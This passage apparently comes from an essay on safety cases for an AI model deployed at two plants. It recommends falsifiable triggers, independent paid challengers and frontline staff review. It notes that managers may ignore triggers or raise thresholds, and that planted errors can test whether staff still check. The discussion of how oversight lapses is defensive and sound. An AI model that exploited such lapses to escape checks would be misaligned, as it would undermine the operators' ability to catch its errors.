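The two plants' cases avoid some of this because they specify which results would prove them wrong and what happens if those results occur. A plant can also ask someone who did not write the case to challenge it, and pay that person the same whether or not the assistant is approved. The people who do the work should read the case too. A night-shift technician at Plant B could easily have pointed out that the second check was not independent.

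Managers can ignore a trigger in a safety case, or raise a threshold after the plant crosses it. The record of decisions is therefore a better guide to whether the safety case is in use than the quality of the document. If a safety case has not led to any restrictions in two years, the staff may have been checking well, or nobody may have been checking. An outsider could find out by planting new errors and seeing whether staff catch them.
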